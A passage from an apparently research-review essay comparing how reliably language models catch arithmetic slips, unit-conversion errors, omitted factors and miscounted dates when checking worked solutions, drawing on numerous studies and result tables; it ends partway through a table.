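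In the pump example, the solution with the arithmetic slip gives 46 × 2.5 as 105 and then multiplies 105 by 3.785. Both uses of 105 match, so a checker that only compared numbers would accept them. The same can happen in longer calculations. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) describes a model's solution that gives the remainder of 1,024 divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1 and reuses the wrong value in later products. The final answer agrees with those products, so a search for contradictions between the working and the answer finds nothing.

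A checker that only matches numbers would also miss the unit slip, since nothing in the solution contradicts 523 litres. *The Validation Gap* therefore removes the reason to expect arithmetic slips to be easier to catch, but it does not show that they are harder to catch than unit slips. A checker would also have to recognise false conversion factors from memory to produce the ranking seen with GPT-4.

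The experiment is also a problem for that part of the argument, because these models approved 5 + 8 = 16 even though 5 + 8 = 13 is at least as familiar as 60 minutes in an hour. Familiarity alone evidently doesn't guarantee that a small model will notice a contradiction. The same models might also approve a solution that used 100 minutes in an hour, if every later step were consistent with it. Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test conversion factors or larger models.

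### Mistakes that models made themselves

*LSR-BEN* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison on newer models and on errors that nobody planted. The test contains 3,595 solutions by 15 language models to problems in science and logic, and human annotators marked the first wrong step and its type. Computational errors are miscalculations. Knowledge-based errors rely on a false fact from outside the problem. These would seem to include wrong conversion factors, though most probably concern subjects such as biology. The test has no separate type for unit conversions or dates.

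Each model had to find the first wrong step. It missed an error if it accepted that step and everything before it. It could also fail by marking an earlier, correct step as wrong. The table gives the share of errors that the four best general-purpose models missed and the share they located exactly.

| Model | Computational, missed | Knowledge-based, missed | Computational, located | Knowledge-based, located |
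|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43% | 16% | 22% | 50% |
| Kimi K2 | 55% | 36% | 26% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 33% | 46% | 49% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19% | 31% | 49% | 49% |
| Mean | 36% | 29% | 36% | 47% |

On average, the models missed more computational errors than knowledge-based ones, but much of that difference came from GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 missed more knowledge-based errors. So did all four process reward models, which are trained specifically to score each step of a solution. On average, these four missed 55% of computational errors and 67% of knowledge-based ones. Two of them were trained only on mathematics and may have lacked the scientific facts, but that can't explain the results of the other two, which were trained on other kinds of reasoning.

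Subject differences also complicate the comparison, because most of the roughly 150 computational errors came from chemistry and physics, while most of the knowledge-based ones came from biology and computer science. GPT-5.5 located 31% of all first errors in chemistry but 49% in computer science, so some of its difficulty with computational errors may come from difficulty with chemistry. LSR-Ben supports the view that a checker can be worse at catching arithmetic errors than factual ones, but it doesn't show that checkers generally are.

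### From older models to current ones

The four general-purpose models in the table answered with their reasoning mode switched off. This matters because a model that reasons in writing can get around the order of layers that Bertolazzi and colleagues found. Once it has written "46 × 2.5 = 115", the 115 is part of the text and enters the next round of processing at the first layer, so the model can compare it with the solution's 105. Writing out the calculation in effect does what the researchers did by hand when they fed later activity back to an earlier layer.

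Reasoning did help some models on LSR-Ben. GPT-5.5's combined score, which balances accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, rose from 44 to 52 in chemistry and from 53 to 67 in physics. Gemini 3.8 Flash started higher and gained less than two points in each subject. Sun, Zhang and colleagues don't break these results down by type of error, so the gains could have come from better arithmetic, better use of facts or both.

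GPT-4's 68% is therefore a poor guide to what a current model will catch when it has time to reason, and Claude Fable 5.1 caught every flawed worksheet in Nusrat's test. The gap is probably no longer as large, but its cause may remain, because a reasoning model can redo a sum in writing but doesn't always do so. In the audit by Taşaltı and colleagues, judges from 2026 accepted solutions with a changed number in the middle almost as often as unaltered ones, provided the final answer was still correct. Arithmetic slips are most likely to remain the harder kind to catch when a checker must answer at once, as GPT-4 did in 2023 and GPT-5.5 did with reasoning switched off. That would also depend on the conversions being common ones, such as minutes to hours, rather than mix-ups between kinds of gallon.

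## The view that the missing fact matters, not the kind of slip

When a solution to the pump problem converts 115 gallons by writing 115 × 4.546 = 523, a checker can ask whether a US gallon is really 4.546 litres. Suppose instead that the problem says 3% of the water leaks from the hose and asks how much arrives, but the solution forgets the leak. It multiplies 115 by 3.785 and gets 435 litres instead of 422. The conversion factor and the multiplication are both correct, so the checker has to notice that a factor of 0.97 is missing.

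On the third view, whether a checker catches an error depends much more on whether a fact is wrong or missing than on whether the error is an arithmetic slip or a unit-conversion slip. The checker can test a wrong entry because it is written down. When a fact is missing, there is no text to point at, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) explains for facts left out of medical notes, so the checker has to work out what a complete solution would contain.

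A unit slip can be a wrong entry, such as using the British gallon, or an omission, such as turning 115 gallons into 115 litres without converting. That omission leaves a clue because the unit changes and the number doesn't, whereas a missing factor without a unit, such as the 0.97, leaves no such clue. If this view is right, checkers will catch most arithmetic and unit slips and do worst on missing factors without units. They will probably catch more of these omissions when they see only the result, because they then have to do the calculation themselves.

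### Omitted factors in medical physics worksheets

Nusrat tested 12 models in October 2026 on 150 correct and 150 flawed calculations, and counted omitted factors separately from other errors. The calculations covered tasks such as calibrating a radiation beam, setting a treatment dose and choosing the thickness of a shielding wall. Each calculation appeared once as a full worksheet with numbered steps and once as a result alone. The models received all the measurements but had to know some of the formulas. They had one attempt at each item and no tools.

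Of the 150 planted errors, 44 left out a factor, 58 used a wrong formula or quantity, 14 were unit slips and 34 were arithmetic slips. The omitted factors included the allowance for a metal wedge in the beam and the fraction of a radioactive drug that an organ takes up. A checker that only redid the written sums would have caught the arithmetic slips, which were 23% of the errors. The table shows how many errors each model caught in the worksheets and how many false alarms it raised. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tested on only half of the items because they cost more to run.

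| Model | Omitted factor | Wrong formula | Unit slip | Arithmetic slip | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 18/18 | 29/29 | 7/7 | 21/21 | 1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 18/18 | 29/29 | 7/7 | 21/21 | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44/44 | 58/58 | 14/14 | 34/34 | 1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44/44 | 56/58 | 14/14 | 34/34 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44/44 | 56/58 | 14/14 | 34/34 | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 44/44 | 57/58 | 14/14 | 34/34 | 2% |
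| GPT-6 Luna | 33/44 | 55/58 | 14/14 | 33/34 | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 35/44 | 42/58 | 14/14 | 34/34 | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 34/44 | 43/58 | 12/14 | 34/34 | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42/44 | 54/58 | 14/14 | 32/34 | 42% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 44/44 | 55/58 | 13/14 | 32/34 | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30/44 | 38/58 | 14/14 | 22/34 | 61% |

Ten of the 12 models caught every unit slip they were given, but 14 slips are too few to show that such errors are always easy to catch. Some of these slips may have been omitted conversions, which leave mismatched units in the text.

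GPT-6 Luna fits the prediction best. It missed 11 of the 44 omitted factors but only four of the other 106 errors. The two gpt-oss models caught every arithmetic slip and missed about a fifth of the omitted factors, but they missed wrong formulas slightly more often than omitted factors, even though a wrong formula is visible in the solution. To catch either kind of error, the checker has to know the right formula, which the worksheet doesn't supply. The gpt-oss results therefore suggest that the missing fact can be one the checker needs, even when the solution has no gap.

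Gemma missed 14 omitted factors and 12 arithmetic slips. Since it rejected 61% of the correct worksheets, its 68% catch rate for omitted factors is weak evidence of its ability to notice them.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 found a plausible wrong entry harder to catch than a missing factor. Each accepted only two flawed worksheets, and neither of those had a factor missing. Both worksheets corrected a reading for air temperature using a reference of 20 °C, the convention in an international code of practice, but the problem named an American protocol that uses 22 °C. Like the British gallon, 20 °C is a real standard value used in the wrong place.

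The two temperature errors were also tiny, at 0.68% of the result. GPT-6 Luna caught 64% of errors smaller than 5% of the result and 93% of those over 20%. Of its 15 misses, eight were errors under 5% and 11 were omitted factors, so at least four were both. Size may therefore explain part of its trouble with omissions. But small errors weren't harder for every model. In worksheets, gpt-oss-120b caught 86% of errors under 5% and 81% of those over 20%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught all those under 5%. These comparisons are rough because only 22 of the planted errors were under 5%.

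### Hiding the working

GPT-6 Luna caught all 44 omitted factors when it saw only the result. The next table shows how results changed for the four models that missed the most omissions once Nusrat hid the working. Youden's J is calculated here from the omitted factors and all the correct calculations.

| Model | Omitted factors caught, of 44 | False alarms | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 → 44 | 3% → 12% | 0.72 → 0.88 |
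| gpt-oss-120b | 35 → 43 | 5% → 25% | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 34 → 42 | 5% → 39% | 0.72 → 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30 → 42 | 61% → 71% | 0.08 → 0.24 |

All four models caught more omissions, but only GPT-6 Luna and Gemma became better at telling them from correct results. The gpt-oss models rejected more results of every kind, including correct ones.

Most of the weaker models probably checked results by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. Nusrat simulated a checker that rejects any result different from the model's own answer to the same problem. For five of the seven models outside the top five, this rule raised false alarms about as often as the model itself did (12.7% against 12.0% for GPT-6 Luna). GPT-6 Luna gave a wrong "corrected" value with all 18 of its false alarms, so a physicist who trusted them would have introduced errors.

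### One missing correction

In the main test, several otherwise capable models failed to catch one omission from the result alone. Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so a point 101.5 cm away receives about 3% less than a point 100 cm away. In these problems, the machine's calibration applies to the farther point but the tumour lies at the nearer one, so leaving out the inverse-square correction gives the patient 3.0% to 6.5% too much radiation, depending on the beam's energy.

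In a published example, a flawed worksheet multiplies 1.000 × 1.0188 × 1.0042 × 0.8958 × 0.646 × 0.959 and correctly gets 0.5678. But it omits a seventh factor, 1.030, so it gives 317 monitor units (the machine's measure of output) instead of 307.7.

Nusrat built a separate test from 20 versions of this calculation. Six models solved each version and also judged a flawed worksheet, a correct worksheet, a wrong result and a correct result. Three were among the strongest models, and three were weaker and differed in how well they had handled this calculation before. Every figure in the table is out of 20.

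| Model | Own answers correct | Flawed worksheets caught | Correct worksheets rejected | Wrong results caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 14 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |

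The three weaker models accepted 16 to 18 of the flawed worksheets, but for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left the correction out of all its own calculations, and in five of its acceptances it wrote that no correction was needed. It had caught every omitted factor in the main test's worksheets, so its error was specific to this calculation rather than a general difficulty with detecting omissions. gpt-oss-120b could rarely solve the problem.

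GPT-6 Luna provides the best evidence for this view. It solved 17 versions correctly and accepted 16 flawed worksheets, so in at least 13 versions it applied the correction in its own solution but accepted a worksheet that omitted it. It could recall the fact when solving the problem, but seldom did when reading the worksheet.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the opposite difficulty. It caught the omission in every worksheet but accepted 6 of the 20 wrong results shown without working, although it had applied the correction in all 20 of its own calculations. It also rejected six correct results, and for five of them it proposed the value without the correction. The colleague's figure was right in those five cases, so it can't have misled the model. When Claude Opus 5.5 recalculated to check a result, it sometimes dropped a factor that it had applied when solving the same problem. Its J for these results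 was 0.40, compared with 0.95 for results in the main test. So hiding the working doesn't reliably help, even when a model knows the missing fact. The written formula may have helped Claude Opus 5.5 by giving it a list of factors to compare with the ones it expected.

Nusrat chose this correction after seeing models miss it, so the test shows that such failures happen, without showing how common they are.

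### Bringing hidden premises into view

If errors are hard to catch because a fact is missing, checkers should do better when a solution's format makes missing facts visible. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a system designed to do this. It rewrites a solution as a series of states, each listing what the solution has established so far. Each change from one state to the next must be justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. A language model then checks whether the justification accounts for the whole change, and the step passes only if it does. Any premise a step uses must appear in an earlier state.

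In the pump solution, one state would contain "115 US gallons" and the next "523 litres". The computation 115 × 4.546 = 523 doesn't justify that change, because no earlier state gives the size of a US gallon. The solution would have to add "a US gallon is 4.546 litres" as a separate step with a citation, and a judge who looked it up would find that 4.546 litres is the size of a British gallon. Rewriting the solution this way helps much less with catching the arithmetic slip 46 × 2.5 = 105, because the false number is just as visible in ordinary prose.

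Saldivar and Slivinski predicted that rewriting proofs would make hidden premises and invented citations easier to catch, but not arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems. They tested this on 95 proofs, each with one planted error, from 15 subjects including physics and economics. GPT-5.5, with web search, judged each proof twice, once step by step in the rewritten form and once with a single overall verdict.

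| Planted error | Caught step by step | Caught by overall verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 29/32 | 20/32 |
| Invented citation | 20/20 | 18/20 |
| Arithmetic error | 19/20 | 19/20 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13/14 | 13/14 |
| Circular reasoning | 9/9 | 9/9 |

The overall verdicts alone support the third view, since the same model caught 95% of arithmetic errors but only 63% of hidden premises. The results also match the prediction about rewriting. However, the arithmetic half of that prediction was likely to hold anyway, because the model had already caught 19 of 20 errors and rewriting could have added only one.

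False alarms are a bigger concern. In the step-by-step method, models are told to look for errors in many separate judgements, so the method has more chances to reject a correct proof. Saldivar and Slivinski included 15 correct proofs but don't report a false-alarm rate for them. In a smaller set, neither method rejected any of six correct proofs. On 185 answers to expert-level exam questions, with no planted errors, Theoria approved 105, and 91% of those matched the answer key. The 105 answers with the highest overall scores from a single judge matched about as often, at 92% or 93%.

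Rewriting also exposes only the premises that a solution uses. A solution that omits the leaking hose contains no false premise about it. The system checks that every entry in the first state comes from the problem, but that check doesn't show whether the solution used every relevant fact. A judge given the problem might still notice the leak, but the format wouldn't make the omission visible.

### Telling the checker what to look for

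Omissions are also hard to catch outside calculations. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took step-by-step explanations of moral judgements about pictured situations and altered each one by removing a needed premise, introducing a contradiction or inventing a detail. Omissions were the hardest for all six models tested, which caught 30–68% of them, compared with 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of invented details. People also found omissions hardest, catching 39% of them and more than 65% of each of the other two errors.

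The models' results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, the judge caught 31% of omissions and raised false alarms on 20% of sound explanations. Adding definitions of the three kinds of error raised the catch rate to 79% without increasing false alarms. Adding an instruction to look for a missing premise raised the catch rate to 90%, but the judge then rejected half of the sound explanations. Youden's J for omissions, which is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, was 0.11, 0.59 and 0.40 for the three prompts.

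Part of the difficulty is that checkers don't look for gaps unless told that gaps count as errors, and if the instruction is too pointed, they report gaps that don't matter. The problem may look worse in moral arguments than it is in calculations, because a reader can reasonably accept an argument that skips an obvious premise, while leaving a factor out of a calculation usually changes the answer.

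Rewording helped much less when Fox and colleagues asked models to check medical notes against transcripts of consultations. They measured how often a model scored a flawed note below an otherwise identical correct one, so guessing would give 50%. Eight versions of the checker did this 79–94% of the time when the note contained added or altered information, but only 50–63% of the time when a fact was missing. New wording, majority votes and automatic tuning of the prompt changed how readily the checkers flagged problems, but didn't make them usefully better at finding omissions. Length may partly explain the difference from Park and colleagues' results, since a consultation typically contained 25 to 33 important facts.

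Fox and colleagues had more success when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This let it check for specific facts instead of searching for an unknown omission. The method still missed most omissions. One version caught 25% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, and another caught 37% at 6.2%.

Before reading the worksheet, a checker of calculations could likewise list the factors that the formula needs. Nusrat's prompt told models to check the formula, the numbers and the arithmetic in every step, which directs attention to what is already on the worksheet. No one has tested whether a list would have helped GPT-6 Luna, but the model could have written one.

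Two other studies support this view. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models found removed text much more easily when a placeholder marked the gap. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), three models reviewed answer keys and caught 71–86% of wrong entries, but the two smaller models restored only 10–15% of missing entries. The largest restored 38% but also proposed more than five unsupported additions for each correct key.

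### When a wrong number does more harm than a gap

In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) found that four models accepted 78–99% of worked solutions from which a required step had been deleted. The largest model rejected 29% of solutions with an invented fact and only 5% of those with a deleted step. This is weaker support for the third view than it appears, because deleting a step doesn't necessarily make a solution wrong. If the pump solution leaves out the line 29 + 17 = 46 and still multiplies 46 by 2.5, its answer is correct. The prompt asked whether the answer followed, so accepting such a solution is reasonable. Forgetting the leak, however, changes the answer.

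The pattern reversed when a model had to continue a solution instead of judging it. Madiraju altered one value partway through a solution and had a small model finish it. The model reached the correct answer 78% of the time when the value was missing and 23% of the time when it was replaced with a wrong one. The model had to work out a missing value again but could use a wrong one directly. A model finishing someone else's pump calculation may therefore be more likely to get the answer wrong if the conversion factor is wrongly given as 4.546 than if it is left blank.

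## Whether miscounted days are harder than wrong conversions

A US gallon is always 3.785 litres, so a checker that has this figure can use it in any problem. The number of days in three months depends on the starting date, so a checker has to work it out each time. Three months starting on 1 February last 89 days in a non-leap year, and three months starting on 1 July last 92.

The number also depends on a counting rule, which the text may not state. In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) studied UK employment cases in which a worker had three months "beginning with" an event, such as a dismissal, to bring a claim. Under the rule they applied, the period for a dismissal on 15 March starts that day and ends on 14 June, three calendar months later less one day. Forgetting to subtract the day gives 15 June, and treating three months as 90 days gives 12 June.

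All three dates look plausible. Giving 15 June instead of 14 June lengthens a 92-day period by about 1%, whereas confusing US and imperial gallons changes a volume by 20%. The extra day can still decide a case, because a claim brought on 15 June is too late.

Each of the three views gives a reason to expect models to have trouble catching miscounted days. The sums that follow the miscount are correct, the wrong number contradicts no familiar fact, and the checker may have to supply the counting rule. But experiments on dates mostly test how well models solve problems, so they are only weak evidence about how well models check solutions.

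### Deadlines in tribunal cases

Zhyrko and colleagues compared two ways of finding a legal deadline. In one, a language model read the case and gave the answer. In the other, a model only extracted the dates, and a calendar program counted the days. The seven test cases came from six judgments of the UK Employment Appeal Tribunal, one of which involved two statutes and so provided two cases. All six judgments were published after the models' training data ended.

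The counting in these cases involves more than three months less a day. Before claiming, a worker has to contact Acas, the public conciliation service, which pauses the time limit until Acas issues a certificate. The worker then has at least one month from the certificate to claim. Suppose the deadline would otherwise be 14 June. If conciliation pauses the time limit for 21 days in May, the deadline moves to 5 July. If the pause lasts nine days and ends on 10 June, adding nine days gives only 23 June, so the one-month minimum applies and the deadline is 10 July.

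The researchers removed every sentence that gave the deadline, the number of days or the ruling on lateness. They gave four models the rest of each judgment, along with the statute and the conciliation rule, and asked for a deadline, a verdict and the arithmetic. One judgment didn't contain enough dates to work out a deadline, so the table covers only six deadlines.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Correct deadlines | Average error in the deadline |
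|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 1/7 | 0/6 | 87.2 days |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3/7 | 0/6 | 77.3 days |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1/7 | 0/6 | 99.0 days |
| GPT-5.4 | 3/7 | 3/6 | 50.5 days |

The three smaller models subtracted the final day in only one of their 21 responses, while GPT-5.4 did so in all seven of its responses. The smaller models never handled the conciliation pause correctly.

But a forgotten day can't explain average errors of 50 to 99 days. Some models invented missing certificate dates, and others counted from the wrong event. In one case about a series of acts, all four models placed the end of the series 206 days away from the tribunal's date. That was arguably a difference of legal opinion, since the appeal judgment treated the tribunal's choice as one of several open to it. So the study shows that models get legal deadlines badly wrong, but much of the error comes from how they choose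 the date to count from.

GPT-5.4 also contradicted itself in two cases, where its arithmetic showed that the claim was late but its verdict was that the claim was in time. The three GPT models did this in six of 21 responses, always in the same direction. The reply format put the verdict before the arithmetic, so the models may have settled on an answer before calculating, as GPT-4 may have done in the test by Li and colleagues. Another weakness of the verdict scores is that a model could guess the earlier ruling without counting, because the side that appeals is the side that lost.

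When people supplied the dates, the calendar program reproduced six of the seven rulings and both deadlines that judges stated. The exception was the judgment with missing dates.

The program did less well when a language model supplied the dates. It then had to match the event named in the statute, such as the "effective date of termination", to an event in the model's list, such as "dismissal". It abstained if it found no match or found several with different dates. Zhyrko and colleagues ran the seven cases with two models, each reading both the full and the shortened judgments, for 28 runs. The program abstained in 14. It gave the right verdict in 12 of the other 14, but the right number of days in only nine. Two of the three wrong counts began a day early, which didn't change the verdict because the claim was 61 days late.

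To test both methods close to the deadline, the researchers moved the starting event in each case one day at a time, up to 30 days either side of the point where the claim became late. This gave 61 versions of each case, or 427 in all. They used two small open models, Gemma 4 E4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Answered | Correct, of all 427 | Correct, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma alone | 100% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
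| Gemma with the program | 67% | 60.4% | 90.2% |
| Llama alone | 100% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Llama with the program | 41% | 33.5% | 82.2% |

On the 286 versions that both Gemma methods answered, the program was right 90.2% of the time and Gemma alone 61.2%. Over all 427 versions, with abstentions counted as errors, the program did slightly worse than Gemma alone. The program abstained when it couldn't identify the event, which had little to do with how hard the case was. Gemma alone got 72% of those versions right.

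As the starting date moves, the verdict should change once in each of the seven cases, from late to in time. Gemma's verdict changed 68 times in total and Llama's 117. Moving a dismissal by one day could therefore change the verdict from late to in time, and moving it by another day could change it back.

These percentages effectively rest on only seven cases, because the 61 versions of each are nearly identical. Weighting each case equally narrows the gap to 87% against 66%. The same program also produced the answer key, so the test could not reveal a mistake in the program's counting rules. The models working alone were small and did not include GPT-5.4, which had subtracted the final day every time.

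### How far out the counts are

Zhyrko and colleagues tested counting without the legal text by generating short problems that stated the starting date and the period, so the models didn't have to work out which event started the count. They chose awkward dates such as 31 January and 29 February. Gemma got 67% right when the period was in digits, 57% when it was in words and 47% when it was an expression such as "a fortnight". Llama got 63%, 40% and 23%.

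In *PRIMETIME*, Gaere and von Wangenheim (2026) reduced the task further, to adding 250 days to a given date. For 15 March 2024, the answer is 20 November 2024. They tested 13 commercial models, most from 2025 or earlier, on 100 dates with nine prompts. Depending on the prompt, GPT-5 scored 88% to 97%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71% to 100%, Claude 4.0 Sonnet 57% to 95%, and GPT-4o mini 22% to 30%.

When models failed, they typically missed the correct date by more than 100 days. A checker could reject a date that far off without counting the days. This is evidence against the assumption that miscounts are usually off by one and so too small to notice.

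However, the task doesn't test the most common one-day mistake, which is choosing the wrong rule for whether the starting date counts, because "Add 250 days" settles that rule. The dates also ran from the year 1000 to the year 9999, a far wider range than most real calculations need. Models can evidently be off by months on long additions, but the test doesn't measure how often they drop a day over a short span, such as 3 March to 17 April.

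*Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Ruddell, 2026) gives an example of a one-day mistake. Asked what day of the week 31 January is if 1 January is a Monday, Phi-3-mini, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B all answered Tuesday. The correct answer is Wednesday, because 31 January is 30 days later, which is four weeks and two days. A person would get Tuesday by counting Monday as the first of the two extra days.

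The same models also gave three minutes as the time needed to cut a rope into three pieces at one minute per cut. The correct answer is two minutes, because three pieces need only two cuts. The models may therefore have trouble counting gaps and endpoints in general, rather than trouble with the calendar. This evidence comes from one question of each kind, put to three small models, so it shows that the mistake occurs but not how common it is.

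### Why dates may be difficult for models

Gaere and von Wangenheim also trained small models to add days to dates, and the results suggest that the lack of a fixed factor makes the task harder. After training on 50,000 examples, a model with half a billion parameters correctly added 250 days to every date in the test. It needed far more training when the number of days varied.

| Days to add | Correct after 50,000 examples | Correct after 1 million examples |
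|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 98.7% | 100% |
| 1 to 100 | 87.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 to 250 | 70.2% | 99.9% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 6.4% | 93.5% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 0.2% | 12.3% |

Learning to add 250 days is a little like learning a conversion factor because the shift is the same each time, although the lengths of months and years vary. Most real day counts are more like the tasks in the lower rows. But Gaere and von Wangenheim didn't train a model on unit conversions for comparison, and varying the factor might make conversions harder to learn too.

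Another possible cause is the way models read dates. A language model receives text in chunks called tokens, and the boundaries often fall in odd places. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of 20250312, which can become 202, 503 and 12. The middle token joins the last digit of the year to both digits of the month.

They devised a score for how badly a tokeniser, the software that splits text into chunks, breaks up a date. The score rises when the tokeniser splits the year, month or day, loses the separators, uses extra tokens or departs from a sensible split. Across six models and dates from four periods, accuracy tended to be lower where the score was higher, with a correlation of −0.61. Across six ways of writing dates, the correlation was −0.42.

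Those correlations come from questions about a passage of text, such as which team a footballer played for on a given date, not from counting days. Bhatia and colleagues also tested date arithmetic, with questions such as what date falls 10,000 days before another, and ten models scored between 24% and 65%. Fragmentation can't explain all of that spread. The Qwen2.5 models share a tokeniser that splits dates into single digits, yet their scores rose from 31% for the smallest to 51% for the largest.

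The same ten models correctly judged whether two differently written dates were the same at least 88% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. So they could usually read the dates even when they couldn't count from them. Tests on the internals of Qwen2.5 models suggest that they read a date by combining its fragments. For dates before 2010, the 7-billion-parameter model had done this by its fourth layer, about a seventh of the way through, while the smallest model needed half of its layers.

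In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) examined whether temporal reasoning depends more on how dates are split into tokens or on how a model represents time internally. They tested 20 models on 15,000 questions in five languages. In Hausa, for which models have little training text, the correlation between date fragmentation and accuracy in date arithmetic was −0.97, compared with −0.17 in English.

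To test the internal explanation, researchers tried to read a date's year, month and day from a model's internal state with a linear formula. The better this worked in English, the more accurate the model tended to be, with a correlation of 0.77, though the accuracy figure combined date arithmetic with time zones and the order of events. In a joint analysis of 285,000 answers, the internal ordering of time was a better predictor than fragmentation in English, German and Chinese, but a worse one in Arabic and Hausa.

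This is a correlation, so models that represent time neatly may just be better overall. The link was also strongest for years and weaker for months and days. Counting from 3 March to 17 April depends only on months and days, so the finding may have little bearing on the pump problem.

Tokenisation doesn't explain why day counts would be harder than conversions, either. Tokenisers split numbers such as 4.546 as well as dates, and neither study measured how much this splitting harms conversions.

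### Judging a date instead of producing one

In *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, Zhong, Li and Lai (2026) compared conversions with calendar problems in a task closer to checking. They tested TypeSafe AI's model Jev, which picks from a list of options instead of writing an answer. Each problem appeared twice, once with the right answer among three candidates and once with three wrong candidates, and both lists also included a "None" option. Choosing "None" when all three candidates were wrong resembles rejecting a wrong answer shown without its working.

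| Task | Correct when the right answer was listed | Correct when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Calendar arithmetic | 12/20 | 0/20 |
| Time calculation | 80/80 | 49/80 |
| Purchase totals | 94/100 | 24/100 |
| Adding and subtracting three numbers | 99/100 | 7/100 |

Jev rejected every set of wrong conversions and accepted every wrong date. With only 20 problems of each kind, its true rejection rate could be as low as 83% for the conversions and as high as 17% for the dates, but chance still can't explain a gap this wide.

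Jev did almost as badly on plain sums (last row) as on calendar problems. Given 674 + 27 − 60, which is 641, it accepted 639 from a list of 642, 639 and 644. The results therefore suggest that unit conversions are unusually easy to judge, which fits GPT-4's results in the test by Li and colleagues. They don't show that calendar problems are harder to judge than arithmetic.

The number and type of operations may explain why. Jev rejected wrong answers to single multiplications 98% of the time and to single divisions 96% of the time. When a problem combined either operation with an addition or subtraction, it rejected at most three out of ten sets of wrong answers. A simple conversion takes one multiplication or division, while a day count usually takes several additions and subtractions. Jev might do as badly on a conversion that also requires addition, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit.

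Jev also had more trouble rejecting small errors. In problems about stock levels, it rejected 20% of the lists in which every wrong candidate was within 5 of the right answer, and 88% of those in which the wrong candidates were about 200 away. This supports the idea that an off-by-one count is hard to reject, at least for a model that judges without writing anything down.

Jev failed partly because it chose "None" too rarely. Zhong and colleagues found that treating the answer as "None" whenever Jev gave that option a probability of at least 3% raised correct rejections of plain sums from 7% to 79%. Accuracy when the right answer was listed fell only from 99% to 97%. When Jev had to call each sum true or false, it rejected all three wrong sums 99% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that reasons in writing, made no mistakes on the same lists of sums. Jev's score of 0 out of 20 on the calendar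 questions is therefore a poor guide to how a reasoning model would do.

In another *PRIMETIME* task about dates, a user needs 250 days to prepare for an event and asks whether there is enough time. There are only 238 days from 2 January to 27 August 2028, so the answer is no. Claude 4.5 Opus was right 54% to 68% of the time with prompts that didn't ask for reasoning, little better than chance, and 100% of the time with prompts that did. Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 99% with every prompt. So a model that fails to judge a deadline when it answers immediately may judge it perfectly after writing out the count, as models can with multiplication.

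Neither task gives the model a worked solution containing a miscounted day. Li and colleagues did plant miscounts alongside arithmetic slips, and GPT-4 caught 96% of the miscounts and 68% of the arithmetic slips. But their miscounts were in short lists of named days, such as Sunday, Tuesday and Thursday, which a model can check by counting the names. To see that 3 to 31 March is 29 days, not 28, it has to know to include both end dates.

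Many checkers solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so their own counting mistakes would affect both catch rates and false alarms. Zhyrko and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 six questions separately about each tribunal case, including the deadline, the date of the claim and the number of days between them. In four of the seven cases, the answers contradicted one another. A checker whose dates change from one question to the next will sometimes reject a correct deadline. Asking all six questions together removed the contradictions, but correct verdicts fell from five to four.

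Consistent answers don't help catch a mistake if the model that writes an answer and the model that checks it both make that mistake. In Ruddell's example, any two of the models would have made the same mistake with 31 January.

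## How often models make these slips themselves, and whether they register them

Experimenters choose how many errors of each kind to plant, so their tests don't show how often models make those errors on their own. If models solving problems almost never used a wrong conversion factor, a checker that missed half of all unit slips would do little harm. A model's internal state might also change when its working contains an error. If so, software could detect slips that the model never mentions.

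### Wrong answers to engineering problems

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 150 engineering problem templates, which a program fills with fresh numbers. Its latest version tests 11 models from 2025 and 2026. Three experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four models and classified it by the first error that applied from a list of six kinds, ordered from most to least fundamental. The table gives the majority verdicts.

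| Main error | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemma 4 26B | gpt-oss-20b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong setup | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
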